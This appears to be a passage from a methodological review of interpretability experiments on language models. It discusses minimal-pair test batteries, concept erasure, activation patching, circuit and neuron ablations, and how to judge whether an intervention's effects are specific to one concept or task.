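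A collapse shows that the intervention changed the representation of the concept, but not that the model used that representation. A model's representations do not always predict its behaviour. Agarwal and colleagues trained probes to recover the grammatical structure of sentences, and across 32 models they found no significant overall relationship between the probes' success and the models' accuracy on grammatical pairs. When they checked whether a probe had found the particular link between words on which a pair depends, such as the link from subject to verb, the probe's success or failure matched the model's on only 40 to 60% of items. An intervention that shrinks all activations also brings every pair closer together, whatever the concept, so measuring distances requires control pairs just as measuring accuracy does.

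The choice of score can change the result even with the same model and items. White and Arase compared sentence probabilities with a prompt asking whether each sentence is grammatical, scored by the probability of "Yes". The instruction-tuned version of Gemma 4 31B got 58.9% of pairs right by sentence probability and 88.3% by the prompt. A much smaller base model from the same family got 77.3% by sentence probability and 52.9% by the prompt. If a battery used only the prompt, the small model would start so close to chance (50%) that an intervention could hardly lower its accuracy further. The large model would have the same problem, to a lesser degree, in a battery that used only sentence probability.

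An effect can also nearly disappear under one of the scores. One set of pairs tests which verbs can go without an object. When White and Arase replaced common words with very rare ones, accuracy on these pairs fell by 14.4 points under the prompt but by only 1.6 under sentence probability, where it had started 20 points lower. Using both scores helps avoid concluding that an ability is unaffected when the measure is too weak to show the effect.

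### What a pair controls for

Many batteries can draw on existing minimal pairs. The standard collection for grammar is *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019), which has 67 sets of 1,000 English pairs generated from templates written by linguists. The combined judgements of human raters matched the intended answer 96.4% of the time. Separate sets test agreement, the interpretation of words such as "himself", and negative polarity items, which are words such as "ever" that normally need a negation or similar word nearby. A researcher who removes grammatical number from a model can therefore use agreement sets as target tasks and most others as control tasks.

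CausalGym, a 2024 benchmark, adapts linguistic minimal pairs to test interventions. COMPS and EWoK cover conceptual knowledge. Each COMPS pair attributes the same property to one thing that has it and another that lacks it. EWoK combines two contexts with two continuations, each plausible in only one context. Researchers can use either dataset to score the same words in two contexts, as in the robin example.

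Minimal pairs are popular as a way to control for word frequency, sentence length and topic, but they do so only if both sentences share these features. Adding "not" adds a token, and every extra token lowers a sentence's total log probability, so "The soup was not warm" would usually have a lower total than "The soup was warm" regardless of meaning. Comparing it with "The soup was very warm" makes the lengths equal, though "not" and "very" still differ in frequency. An extra token also shifts later words, which matters for interventions at a fixed position.

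White and Arase tested how well minimal pairs cancel out the effect of word frequency by regenerating all of BLiMP at three frequency levels. The typical word at the rarest level was over 100 times less common than at the most frequent level. With rarer words, sentence probabilities fell sharply, but the accuracy of seven base models fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 points, so on average the pairs cancelled most of the effect.

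The average hides large differences between constructions. On one set of passive sentences, accuracy fell by 14.1 points. The two sentences in these pairs contain different verbs, as in "Splicers weren't readjusted" and the ungrammatical "Splicers weren't flounced". To choose correctly, a model has to distinguish "readjust", which takes an object, from "flounce", which usually doesn't, so the item tests two rare verbs as well as the passive. Agreement pairs were more robust because the contrast is in the ending of a word. In one agreement set, rare words raised accuracy by 9.1 points, possibly because common words can be misleading. White and Arase give the example of "The man bags", where the verb "bags" looks like a plural noun.

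Faults in badly generated items can also be mistaken for failures of the model. Three native speakers judged 720 pairs from 12 of the constructions. In the eight constructions chosen because the models did worse with rarer words, the judges picked the intended sentence about 82% of the time at the highest word-frequency level and 59% at the lowest. Most of their other responses were "cannot decide". Keeping only the items that at least two judges had answered as intended reduced the models' drop in prompt score from 6.7 to 4.2 points.

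A pair can also control for frequency and length but still not require the concept. *Investigating BERT's Knowledge of Language* (2019) compared BERT with a bag-of-words model, which represents the words in a sentence but not their order. When the sentences differed in whether they contained a negative polarity item, both models were nearly perfect, since detecting the word was enough. When the sentences contained the same words but their order put the item inside or outside the reach of the negation, BERT could rank them almost perfectly, but the bag-of-words model could not. Only the second kind of pair tests a grammatical relationship, so an intervention that removes that relationship might not affect results on the first kind at all. Running a bag-of-words model on a new set of pairs can reveal such shortcuts and takes little compute.

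### Assembling a battery

Building a battery starts with choosing the concepts. Suppose a researcher plans to remove negation from an open model. Sentiment is a hard test because sentences with negative sentiment often contain negations, and even an ideal erasure alters correlated concepts. Grammatical number has little to do with negation, so including it as well can show whether the damage extends to unrelated abilities, though testing number alone could miss the damage to sentiment. Removing each of the three concepts in turn fills in the effect matrix, in which each concept's target task is a control task for the other two.

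Each concept needs its own pairs. For negation, a target pair might use the robin item. A particularly informative control pair contains a negation that does not affect the answer, such as "The keys that are not on the table are" and the same words ending in "is". If accuracy also falls on this pair, the intervention may have damaged the processing of any sentence that contains "not", which a control task made only of affirmative sentences would not reveal.

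The tasks should share a format. If the negation task uses the probability of one word and the number task asks for a written answer, a difference between the intervention's effects on them may come from the format. The number of options and sentence length should also match as far as possible. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, has a task in which every name is a single token in all the models tested. Otherwise an intervention on "the name" would cover one position in some sentences and two in others.

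The next step is to run the battery on the intact model to find tasks that are too hard, too easy or much harder than the others. Mueller and colleagues concentrated on model-task pairs with at least 75% accuracy (as reported in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025). *RAVEL* generally keeps only items that the model answers correctly. Filtering items this way makes sense for studying how a model succeeds, but it affects how to interpret an ablation. A filtered task starts at 100%, so a disturbance can lower its score but not raise it, and even random noise looks like damage. Running a random control intervention on the same items shows how much of the fall to expect from noise.

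The researcher should set the pass thresholds before intervening, and the number of items limits how strict they can be. Suppose the target score must fall by at least 10 points and each control score by no more than 2. On a control task with 1,000 pairs, the intervention turns 30 right answers wrong and 20 wrong answers right, a net fall of 1 point with a standard error of about √50 / 1,000, or 0.7 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from a rise of 0.4 points to a fall of 2.4, so even 1,000 pairs are not quite enough to confirm that the true fall is within the 2-point limit. With 100 pairs and the same proportions, the standard error is 2.2 points, and a fall of 5 points would be compatible with the result.

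Thresholds set after seeing the results are easy to fit to them. A researcher who tests three concepts at 12 layers on five tasks has 180 effects, some of which will be large by chance. Choosing the layer in advance, or on separate pairs, avoids this. The sentences used to fit the eraser should also differ from those in the battery, since a linear erasure is exact only for the data used to fit it.

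The researcher intervenes only after that, and runs the control interventions at the same strength. *Criterion I3* includes equal strength on the target and control tasks in its definition of a specificity test. It also requires a study to report the control score alongside the target score, and to count specificity as unsatisfied if it had no control.

### Billa's battery on BERT

Billa's battery shows how much can go wrong in a small test of this kind. It is in an appendix to a study of which layers change most during further training. Billa took labelled sentences from three public datasets and used LEACE to erase negation, sentiment and entailment (whether one sentence follows from another) from each of BERT-base's 12 layers. He then measured how much the distances between paired inputs collapsed and compared this with the average for random erasures matched for energy.

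The table shows Δ_C in per cent at the four layers for which he gives values, with the random control in brackets.

| Layer | Negation erased | Sentiment erased | Entailment erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.2 (−0.2) | 2.6 (−0.3) | 0.1 (−0.4) |
| 6 | 3.0 (−0.3) | 3.2 (−0.7) | 1.7 (−0.2) |
| 9 | 6.8 (−0.3) | 7.2 (−0.1) | 3.9 (−0.2) |
| 11 | 9.9 (0.1) | 6.8 (0.1) | 3.1 (0.1) |

Erasing negation at layer 11 reduced the distance between pairs by 9.9%, whereas the random erasures changed it by 0.1%. The effects were larger in the later layers for all three concepts. At layer 3, erasing entailment had almost no effect on the distances.

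The random controls show that not every erasure of the same energy brings the pairs closer together. However, the table reports only how erasing each concept affects that concept's own pairs. If erasing negation had also reduced the distance between sentiment pairs by 9.9%, the table would be the same. To show specificity, the table would also need to include the off-target distances.

A behavioural battery of five tasks and 11 checks tested whether the erasures were specific. Eight of the checks passed, and Billa concludes that the battery confirms the erasures' specificity. The appendix names two of the five tasks and gives one numerical threshold, so readers cannot assess most of the passes from the paper.

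The first failure was in negation_scope_mlm, a task where BERT fills a gap in a template sentence with "not" or "never". The intact model scored 96.3%, and Billa judges the task too easy to show a drop after erasure.

The second was in polarity_nli, the inference task where the score fell 13.3 points at layer 6. The published effect of erasing negation is −0.059, averaged over the deep layers. A negative effect here means the model improved, by about 6 points if the unit is accuracy.

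The fall in accuracy at layer 6 is weak evidence for two reasons besides the low baseline. First, erasing information about the answer should lower accuracy no further than chance, from 59% to about 50%, so lost information can explain only about 9 of the 13.3 points. The rest may be noise or a new bias towards wrong answers, but it is hard to tell because the appendix gives neither the number of pairs nor a margin of error. Second, of the four layers in the table, layer 6 is where erasing negation affected distances least. If the collapse in distance measured how much BERT relies on negation, accuracy should have fallen most around layer 11, but in the deep layers it improved on average.

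The third failure was in the cosine similarity check on the entailment erasure. Billa writes that the similarity falls below 0.95 at three of the 12 layers and gives the values as 0.941 at layer 3, 0.953 at layer 5 and 0.964 at layer 7. Only the first is below 0.95, so the threshold, the values or the number of failing layers must be wrong, and it is unclear from the text which. Billa suggests that the erasure has more impact here because activations for two joined sentences contain less redundancy than those for one.

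Layer 3 looks like a real problem because the erasure had little effect on the concept there. It reduced the distance between entailment pairs by only 0.1%, even though it changed the activations more than at the other two layers listed.

Two of the three failures are therefore missing on-target effects, and the third concerns the general state of the activations. Neither of these two shows that removing negation harmed something else. However, both named tasks are about negation, and both failed. A battery that passes most of its checks but shows no reliable loss on its named target tasks gives little support to a specificity claim, because an erasure that did nothing would also pass the control tasks. In the main text, Billa cautiously calls the erasure analysis supporting evidence and does not count it among the paper's contributions.

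### Swapping a concept

Instead of removing a concept, a researcher can replace its value with the value from another input. This is called an interchange intervention or activation patching. In an example from *RAVEL*, the model first reads "Tokyo is a large city", and the researcher saves the activation at the end of "Tokyo". The model then reads "Paris is in the continent of". At the end of "Paris", the researcher replaces part of the activation:

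h_new = h_Paris + P (h_Tokyo − h_Paris)

P is a projection that keeps only the directions thought to represent the continent. If the model now answers "Asia", those directions determine which continent it names. The control test makes the same swap in "People in Paris speak". The model should still answer "French". If it answers "Japanese", the swap has also transferred the language.

Cause is the share of swaps that pass the first test. Iso is the share that pass the second, averaged over all untargeted attributes.

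*RAVEL* covers five types of entity. The largest group has 3,552 cities, each with six attributes: country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude. The table gives the average of Cause and Iso, in per cent, for several methods of choosing what to swap in Llama 2 7B. The two columns show results for entities and for prompt wordings that were not in the training data.

| What the method swaps | New entities | New wordings |
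|---|---|---|
| The whole activation vector | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Main directions of variation (PCA) | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Features from a sparse autoencoder | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Directions from an adversarial probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Individual neurons, trained on swaps (DBM) | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| A subspace, trained on swaps (DAS) | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| The same, also trained to spare other attributes (MDAS) | 60.1 | 65.6 |

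A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to reconstruct each activation from a few features in a large dictionary. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a subspace directly by searching for directions that, when swapped, produce the intended answer. DAS trains only for the Cause score, while MDAS also trains for the Iso score.

An intervention that does nothing scores about 50, and four of the seven methods scored below that on new entities. Swapping more dimensions generally raised the Cause component and lowered the Iso component. MDAS did best while swapping only about 4% of the dimensions, and its advantage over DAS shows that penalising side effects during training can make an intervention more specific.

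An effect matrix lists the effect of every swap on every attribute. With DAS, swapping the continent also changed the time zone in 62% of cases. MDAS greatly reduced most of these side effects, but it could not separate country from language or latitude from longitude. The same pairs were difficult for all five methods that trained on labels or swaps, so the problem may lie in how the model organises these facts.

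A precise intervention can still get a low Iso score. If a model infers the language of Paris partly from its country, then changing the country to Japan should also change the model's answer about the language to Japanese, even if the intervention directly altered only the country. Iso counts this as a failure because it treats the attributes as independent. A control attribute should therefore be one that the model does not infer from the target attribute, though this is difficult to know in advance. Language and continent, which MDAS could separate, make a better pair than language and country.

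### What later benchmarks found

Mueller and colleagues repeated part of this test on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, using the country, continent and language of cities. Half of the prompts asked about the swapped attribute and half about another one, so doing nothing would again score about 50%. In Llama, averaged over layers, DAS scored 75% for continent, 58% for country and 63% for language. Swapping the best individual neurons scored 68%, 53% and 58%, swapping sparse autoencoder features scored 64%, 50% and 55%, and swapping the entire vector scored 53%, 47% and 47%. Even at its best layer, DAS reached only 64% for country. The ranking of methods was similar to that in *RAVEL*, and sparse autoencoder features were no better than neurons on most of the benchmark.

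Another of their tasks shows that a swap can test precise predictions. The model answers a multiple-choice question, and the hypothesis is that it first works out the position of the right answer and then looks up the letter at that position. Suppose the right answer is the fourth option, labelled D, in the original prompt and the second option, labelled Q, in the other prompt. If the researcher replaces the original position with the one from the other prompt, the model should answer B, the original prompt's second letter. If the researcher replaces the letter instead, it should answer Q. Each variable serves as a control for the other, because confusing them would produce the wrong letter. With DAS, Llama gave the predicted answer in 77% of cases for position and 94% for the letter, averaged over layers. Swapping the whole vector gave 46% and 77%.

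DAS worked poorly for addition. Adding 17 + 25 requires carrying a 1 to the tens, but adding 30 + 47 doesn't. If the model stores the carried digit as a separate variable, replacing it in the first sum with its value from the second should change the answer from 42 to 32. DAS produced the predicted answers in 54% of Llama's cases, on average over layers, and in 31% of Gemma's, which Mueller and colleagues describe as chance. They could not tell whether the models have no such variable or store it in a form that linear methods cannot isolate.

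This ambiguity affects any unsuccessful swap, because the search for the right directions may have failed. More flexible searches can help. Arad and colleagues report that methods that map activations nonlinearly to a few dimensions achieved significant gains in a 2025 competition based on the benchmark, though only one team entered that part of the competition. A more flexible map can also fit the training examples more easily, so it needs a stricter test on new ones. Mueller and colleagues keep a private test set for this purpose. In one task, it contains names and objects absent from the public data.

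### Comparing erasing with swapping

Swapping one value of a concept for another should produce a particular new answer, whereas erasing the concept should only make the model worse, which almost any damage can do. An intervention that broke the model would rarely make it place Paris in Asia, so a high Cause score is evidence against general damage even before any control task is run. The advantage is much smaller for a concept with only two values. If the subject of a sentence is singular and the researcher swaps in "plural", a model that is guessing will choose the predicted answer half the time.

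Swaps also provide a natural control, because swapping a variable between two inputs that share its value should change nothing. For example, replacing the grammatical number of one singular subject with that of another should not affect the output. In the addition task, two randomly chosen sums have the same carried digit about half the time, so about half of random swaps should leave the answer unchanged. If the output changes even when the values match, the swapped directions must contain something besides the intended variable.

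*Criterion I3* recommends comparing an intervention's effects on two similar variables in the same sentence. For example, swapping the directions for the subject's grammatical number might give the predicted answer in 48% of cases, while swapping the same directions has a 4% effect on the object's number. This would count as specific under the guide's criterion. The guide also recommends reporting the ratio of the two effects, which is 12 here, but effects of 12% and 1% would give the same ratio with a much weaker effect on the target.

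Another argument for swaps, which Mueller and colleagues cite, is that swaps set components to values the model really produces, whereas erasure can create activations that no input would produce. This is fully true only if the researcher swaps a whole component. A partial swap combines Tokyo's continent with everything else about Paris, and no ordinary sentence produces that combination either. But the resulting activation is probably still closer to normal than one that encodes no continent at all.

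Erasure can be applied to more tasks than swapping. A swap needs two inputs with known values of the concept, and usually a model that answers both correctly. Erasing negation needs no second input at test time, so the same intervention can run on a maths test, ordinary text or anything else that might reveal damage. This makes erasure better suited to searching for unpredicted side effects.

Erasing a component and swapping its value can also lead to different conclusions about it. Suppose a network stores a label y, which is +1 or −1, in two places, u and v, and answers with the sign of 2u + v. Setting u to zero leaves v, and setting v to zero leaves 2u, so the answer stays correct either way. A researcher who only erased u would wrongly conclude that the network ignores it. Replacing u with the opposite value changes the sum to −2y + y = −y, which flips the answer. Replacing v with its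 opposite gives 2y − y = y, so the answer doesn't change. The erasures show that the network needs only one copy to answer correctly, and the swaps show that u determines the answer when the copies disagree.

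## Ablation experiments that compare many tasks

Researchers who compare an ablation's effects across tasks reason much as neuropsychologists do about patients with brain damage. The ablation corresponds to the injury, but researchers can choose what to remove and test the same damaged model on as many tasks as they need.

### Single and double dissociations

In a single dissociation, damage impairs performance on one task but not another. *Travel Planning Ability in Right Brain-Damaged Patients* also requires the difference between a patient's two scores to be unusual compared with the same difference in a control group. The equivalent condition for a language model is that the gap between an ablation's effects on the two tasks exceeds the gap that random ablations produce.

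Even a clear single dissociation is weak evidence of separate mechanisms, because one task may be more fragile than the other. In the first invented effect matrix, removing negation lowered the score on the negation task by 24 points and on the agreement task by 1 point, but almost any damage might do the same if the negation task is more fragile. The double dissociation in that matrix rules this out, because removing grammatical number lowered the agreement score by 31 points and left the negation score unchanged, so neither task is more fragile in general. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* describes the standard example, in which damage to Broca's area of the brain impairs speech production and damage to Wernicke's area impairs speech comprehension.

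Concluding that each task has its own module requires a further inference. *The modular mind and psychiatry* counts dissociations as support for mental modules but notes that the psychologist David Plaut disagrees. In *Double Dissociation without Modularity* (1995), Plaut damaged an artificial neural network that pronounced words through their meanings. Some damage mainly impaired its pronunciation of concrete words and some mainly impaired its pronunciation of abstract words, although the network had no separable components. *Systemic neuropsychology* points to a substantial literature with similar results in other distributed networks. Two ablations with opposite effects therefore show that the removed parts contribute unequally to the two tasks, but the tasks may still share most of their mechanisms.

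Plaut also warned against relying on individual cases, since lesions of the same size and kind can have different effects. *Wernicke's functional neuroanatomy model of language turns 150* presents data on 30 patients with damage to the same nerve pathway. Their abilities to name pictures and repeat words declined together, with a correlation of 0.73. Yet one patient named 95% of pictures and repeated only 60% of words, while another named 28% and repeated 100%. Seen alone, these two patients would look like a textbook double dissociation. A researcher who runs hundreds of ablations and reports the most striking pair risks the same mistake.

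In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried the lesion method on a system that engineers understand completely. They simulated the chip of an early Atari games console, removed its 3,510 transistors one at a time, and checked whether each of three games would still start. Removing a transistor made no difference in 1,565 cases and stopped all three games in 1,560. In the other 385 cases, it stopped some games but not others, and sometimes only one.

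Jonas and Kording call it grossly misleading to conclude that the chip contains a "Donkey Kong transistor", because the transistors carry out simple steps such as adding bits and none is specialised for a game. They doubt that the pattern would extend to other games, and suggest that lesions would be more informative if the chip could perform a single operation over and over. For language models, minimal pairs come closer to that ideal than a maths exam, which, like a video game, requires many different operations. Testing more tasks also helps, because a part that seems specific to one of three tasks may turn out to matter for forty out of a hundred.

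### Circuits for six tasks

Li and Subramani tested specificity in five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters. Their tasks were two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, choosing the right name in a sentence, a multiple-choice question about colours, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions.

To find a task's circuit, they took 1,000 examples and paired each with a slightly altered prompt that has a different answer. They then used two methods to estimate how much each component contributes to the difference. EAP-IG multiplies the change in a component's activation by the gradient of the output, averaged along a path between the two prompts. RelP replaces the gradient with a relevance signal passed back from layer to layer. The task's circuit consisted of the components that ranked in the top 10% for at least half of the examples. They then set the whole circuit to zero and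 measured accuracy on 200 new examples.

To allow for the capacity that any removal costs, they compared each circuit with a random set of the same size and make-up from outside it. The importance of the circuit for its task is then

necessity = (accuracy after random removal − accuracy after circuit removal) / accuracy of the intact model

Circuits of heads and MLP blocks averaged 0.56 under EAP-IG but 0.11 under RelP. In the two Gemma models, the random control can't be properly matched to the EAP-IG circuit. The top 10% of components typically includes 20 to 24 of the model's 26 MLP blocks, which leaves too few other blocks to form a random set of the same composition. Some of the measured necessity in these models may therefore come from removing more MLP blocks than were removed in the control.

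A high necessity does not make a circuit specific, so they also calculated a specificity gap for each task A:

gap(A) = Δ(A, A) − average of Δ(A, B) over all other tasks B

Δ(A, B) is the fall in accuracy on task A after removing task B's circuit. If removing addition's own circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 60 points, and removing each of the other five circuits lowers it by 58 points on average, the gap is 2 points. The table gives the average gap in percentage points, both for zeroing the circuit and for replacing its activations with their averages.

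| Circuit made of | Method | Gap when zeroed | Gap when averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Single neurons | EAP-IG | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Single neurons | RelP | 26.8 | 30.7 |

The average gap of 5.4 points under RelP comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models, which had gaps of 13 to 14 points. The other three models had gaps between −1.0 and 1.1.

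The gap compares effects within one column of the effect matrix, so a study that reports the gap for only one task cannot detect a hub. In the earlier example of a hub mistaken for the negation component, the negation task has a gap of 37 points. The mistake shows up in the gaps of the other tasks, which fall from 29 to 9 for agreement and from 17.5 to 1 for tense.

Circuits of heads and MLP blocks had small gaps because the circuits for different tasks were largely the same. Under EAP-IG, the circuits for two different tasks shared 56% of their combined components on average. The circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task shared only 23%, so a circuit's contents depended more on the method than on the task.

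Li and Subramani then tested whether components that belonged to one task's circuit and not to another's were specific to that task. Removing them usually harmed other tasks at least as much as their own. Addition was the exception, losing 95% of its accuracy when its components were removed, while the other tasks lost 25%.

The neuron circuits are specific, but they leave out most of what the model uses on any one example. Typically only about 4% of the neurons that mattered most for a given example belonged to the task's circuit, compared with 78 to 89% of heads and MLP blocks. For the task of choosing a name, removing the neuron circuit did not change accuracy. Features from sparse autoencoders, tested only in Gemma 2 2B, were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent from example to example.

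### Neurons for 46 tasks

Han and colleagues found much cleaner separation, in larger models and with more tasks. They divided their 46 tasks into language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning, following the networks that neuroscientists distinguish in the human brain. For each task they used minimal pairs such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16" and gave every neuron the score

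score = (activation on the original − activation on the altered input) × gradient

where the gradient measures how strongly the neuron affects the model's preference for the right answer. They added up the scores over all examples and selected the top 0.1%, which came to between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons per model.

Their main ablation runs the model on one task but gives the neurons selected for another task the values they would have had on the altered input. For instance, the model receives "86 + 15", but the neurons selected for grammatical agreement take the values they would have had on "86 + 16". If addition relies on those neurons, the answer should move towards 102. Han and colleagues never tested a task with its own neurons, so even the effects within a domain come from another task's neurons. The falls in accuracy, in per cent, were as follows:

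| Domain of the removed neurons | Number of tasks | Fall on other tasks in the domain | Fall on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The difference between the columns was statistically significant for every domain except social reasoning (p = 0.07). Language and formal reasoning show a double dissociation, since each set of neurons mattered a great deal for its own domain and little for other domains.

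The averages reported earlier, 25.9% within domains and 2.5% across them, give every pair of tasks equal weight. Formal reasoning supplies 380 of the 580 pairs within domains and has the largest effect. Weighting the four domains equally lowers the within-domain average to 19.1% and leaves the cross-domain average almost unchanged at 2.4%, so the contrast remains large.

The size of the effects also depends on the swap, which removes the correct information and adds misleading information. In one 32-billion-parameter model, swapping the language neurons lowered accuracy on other language tasks by 19.6%, compared with 8.5% for setting them to zero and 6.2% for setting them to their averages. For physical reasoning, the corresponding figures were 14.9%, 3.7% and 1.8%. Effects on other domains stayed below 1% under both zeroing and averaging, so the smaller effects were still larger within the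 domain than outside it.

The results with zeroing are important because the swap can barely detect general damage. If a neuron is essential but has the same activation on "86 + 15" and "86 + 16", swapping its value changes nothing. Such a neuron also gets a score of zero, so the method doesn't select it. Han and colleagues' method therefore selects neurons that distinguish one answer from another, and its results do not rule out a large shared mechanism that all four domains need.

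The datasets alone do not explain the structure either. The same procedure on GPT-2, which handles the language tasks but fails at the reasoning tasks, separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning from one another.

### Units selected by their activity

Researchers can also select units by when they are active, without first measuring their effect on any task. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) borrowed this approach from brain imaging in *The LLM Language Network*. They showed models 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words, and looked for units that responded more strongly to the sentences. A unit here is one entry in the activation vector that a whole layer outputs, so an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 131,072 of them.

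Ten models performed much worse on language benchmarks after their most selective units were ablated. Removing 0.125% of units had an effect of 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for the same number of random units. With 1% removed, the models could no longer continue "The quick brown fox" sensibly. Mistral 7B repeated the word "fool", whereas after random ablations it finished the sentence correctly.

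Results for other abilities were mixed. AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for reasoning units by comparing hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic, and for social units by comparing stories about a person's false belief with stories about an outdated photograph or map. Removing the top 1% of reasoning units had the expected specific effect in three of ten models, and removing social units did in four. The social comparison used only ten stories of each kind, which may be too few to find the right units even if they exist.

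*Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) grouped sparse autoencoder features that activated together across neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 2B. Some groups corresponded to a country or a word, and others to a relation such as "capital of" or "translated into Spanish". The intact model answered every question in three small tasks correctly. The table shows how many points it lost when groups from each task were ablated.

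| Groups removed | Country facts | Word translation | Verb transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Word translation | 0 | 17 | 0 |
| Verb transformation | 27 | 36 | 37 |

The diagonal shows damage to other questions of the same type, not on-target effects, because Deng and colleagues left out questions about the same items and relations as the removed groups. The 17, for instance, is damage to other translations. By this standard, the country groups were highly specific and the translation groups fairly specific, but the verb groups were not, because removing them harmed questions about countries almost as much as questions about other verbs.

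The verb groups may be less specific because of how Deng and colleagues assembled them. For countries and translation, they kept only the features that recurred across prompts, such as those for China in questions about both its capital and its currency. For verbs, they used whatever groups they had found for each prompt, because that steered the model's answers best. These groups could include features that the model also relies on for many other prompts, so the result does not establish that the model lacks a specific mechanism for changing verbs.

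### Why the studies disagree

Most of the apparent conflict between Li and Subramani's results and those of Han and colleagues disappears when one compares neurons with neurons. When Li and Subramani changed only the size of the units, keeping the same tasks and models, the gap rose from 0.7 to 29.4 points. One MLP block in Gemma 2 2B contains 9,216 neurons, and removing the block removes every function those neurons serve. Two tasks can therefore appear to share a component even if they use entirely different neurons within it.

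The two studies still differ in how much off-target damage they found. When Li and Subramani removed another task's neurons from Gemma 2 2B, four of the six tasks lost 26 to 31% of their accuracy, while Han and colleagues found losses of only a few per cent across domains. Li and Subramani removed a larger share of the neurons, which explains part of the difference. Their circuits for that model contained about 0.9% of its neurons on average, nine times the share removed in Han and colleagues' main experiment. When Han and colleagues removed 1%, the loss in other domains rose to 6%, which is still much less than 26%.

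The choice of tasks probably explains some of the remaining difference. Li and Subramani treated hard and easy science questions as different tasks, so any damage that ablating one task's circuit did to the other task reduced the gap. Han and colleagues would have put both in the same domain and counted that damage as within-domain. Three of Li and Subramani's six tasks also share a multiple-choice format. Li and Subramani also used much smaller models, and they note that larger models might have room for more separate circuits.

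The two language studies conflict more directly. AlKhamissi and colleagues write that a model without its language units can't understand its input, and so can't do any task presented in words. Han and colleagues removed language neurons and found almost no effect on reasoning. Both studies used small units, so granularity cannot explain the difference.

The share of neurons removed also can't be the whole explanation. In one demonstration, Han and colleagues zeroed 5% of neurons, more than AlKhamissi and colleagues ever removed, and asked the model about a rubber band left in a hot car. The model made grammatical errors but got the physics right when its language neurons were zeroed, and it wrote well-formed sentences with wrong conclusions when its physical reasoning neurons were zeroed. This was only one question put to one model, but these results would be hard to get if the ablation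 had made the model unable to read.

How each study selected its units seems a better explanation. Comparing sentences with non-words picks out anything that responds more to meaningful text, including units that the model needs to understand a maths problem. Comparing "the key is" with "the keys are" cancels out those general responses and picks out neurons that track a grammatical distinction. So the studies use "language units" to mean different things, and each could be right about the units it tested. In their main experiments, AlKhamissi and colleagues also measured how much ablating language units reduced performance on language benchmarks, with random units as the control. This shows that the selected units matter for language, but cannot show whether they matter for anything else.

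Shared components may reflect real reuse within the model rather than a failure of the method. Li and Subramani point out that models may learn operations that serve many tasks, and that this reuse could help them handle new situations. One attention head shared by all six circuits in Llama-3.2-3B fits this idea. It directs 34% of its attention to the digits in addition problems and 47% to the names in the name task, which suggests that it retrieves the tokens relevant to each task. Another shared head attends mainly to the marker at the start of the text, a common pattern in heads that contribute little on a given input.

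This reply is reasonable as an account of how models work, but it leaves open whether a shared component performs the same useful operation in every task or is just needed for the model to work at all, like a power supply. Ablation gives the same result in both cases. A better test would be to change what the fetching head retrieves and check whether the answer changes to match.

### Varying the dose and matching the damage

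The amount removed affects the result so much that testing a single amount is not enough. A dose-response test repeats the ablation at several sizes and measures the on-target and off-target effects at each one. Han and colleagues did this in the same 32-billion-parameter model. The figures are drops in accuracy in percentage points, with the four domains weighted equally.

| Neurons removed | Same domain | Other domains | Ratio | Difference |
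|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 15.0 | 1.2 | 12.9 | 13.8 |
| 0.1% | 18.3 | 2.0 | 9.0 | 16.3 |
| 1% | 29.0 | 6.2 | 4.7 | 22.8 |
| 5% | 43.0 | 16.6 | 2.6 | 26.4 |

As the dose increases, specificity falls steadily when measured by the ratio but rises when measured by the difference. A single row of the table would not show either trend. The whole table is more convincing because the effect on the same domain is already 15 points at a dose that barely affects the other domains.

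Even the specificity gap can shrink when more neurons are removed. When Li and Subramani removed the top 30% of neurons per example instead of the top 10%, the gap fell from 29.4 to 18.1 points under EAP-IG and from 26.8 to 14.8 under RelP. One likely reason is that the target task had little accuracy left to lose. In Gemma 2 2B, removing addition's own neurons at the 10% setting already eliminated its accuracy, so removing more could only add damage from other circuits.

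Two ablations of unequal strength can also look like a double dissociation. Suppose that both do general damage. The mild one lowers the score on task A by 10 points and on task B by 2, and the severe one lowers A by 20 and B by 50. Each ablation seems to have its own target, because the mild one hurts A more and the severe one hurts B more. But task A loses more from the severe ablation, which supposedly targets B, than from the mild one. In a real double dissociation, each ablation should hurt its target task more than the other task, and each task should lose more from the ablation that targets it than from the other ablation.

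Controls of the same size do not remove this problem, because the damage from zeroing a given number of parameters can vary greatly with which ones are zeroed. In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) zeroed the top 1% of parameters within a set that was important across languages, which raised the perplexity of Qwen2.5-7B from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. Zeroing the top 1% within a set important for one language left the model's overall function largely intact.

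*Structurally Different, Functionally Persistent* (2026) matched its controls more closely. It reports that removing certain parameters eliminates a model's ability to write code, and that neither the number of parameters removed nor their magnitude explains the effect. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible endings, fell by only a few points at the main dose and stayed well above chance at every dose. Perplexity rose but less than doubled. This damage is moderate, but one wrong symbol can break a program, so perhaps any ablation that raised perplexity as much would also have stopped the model from writing working code.

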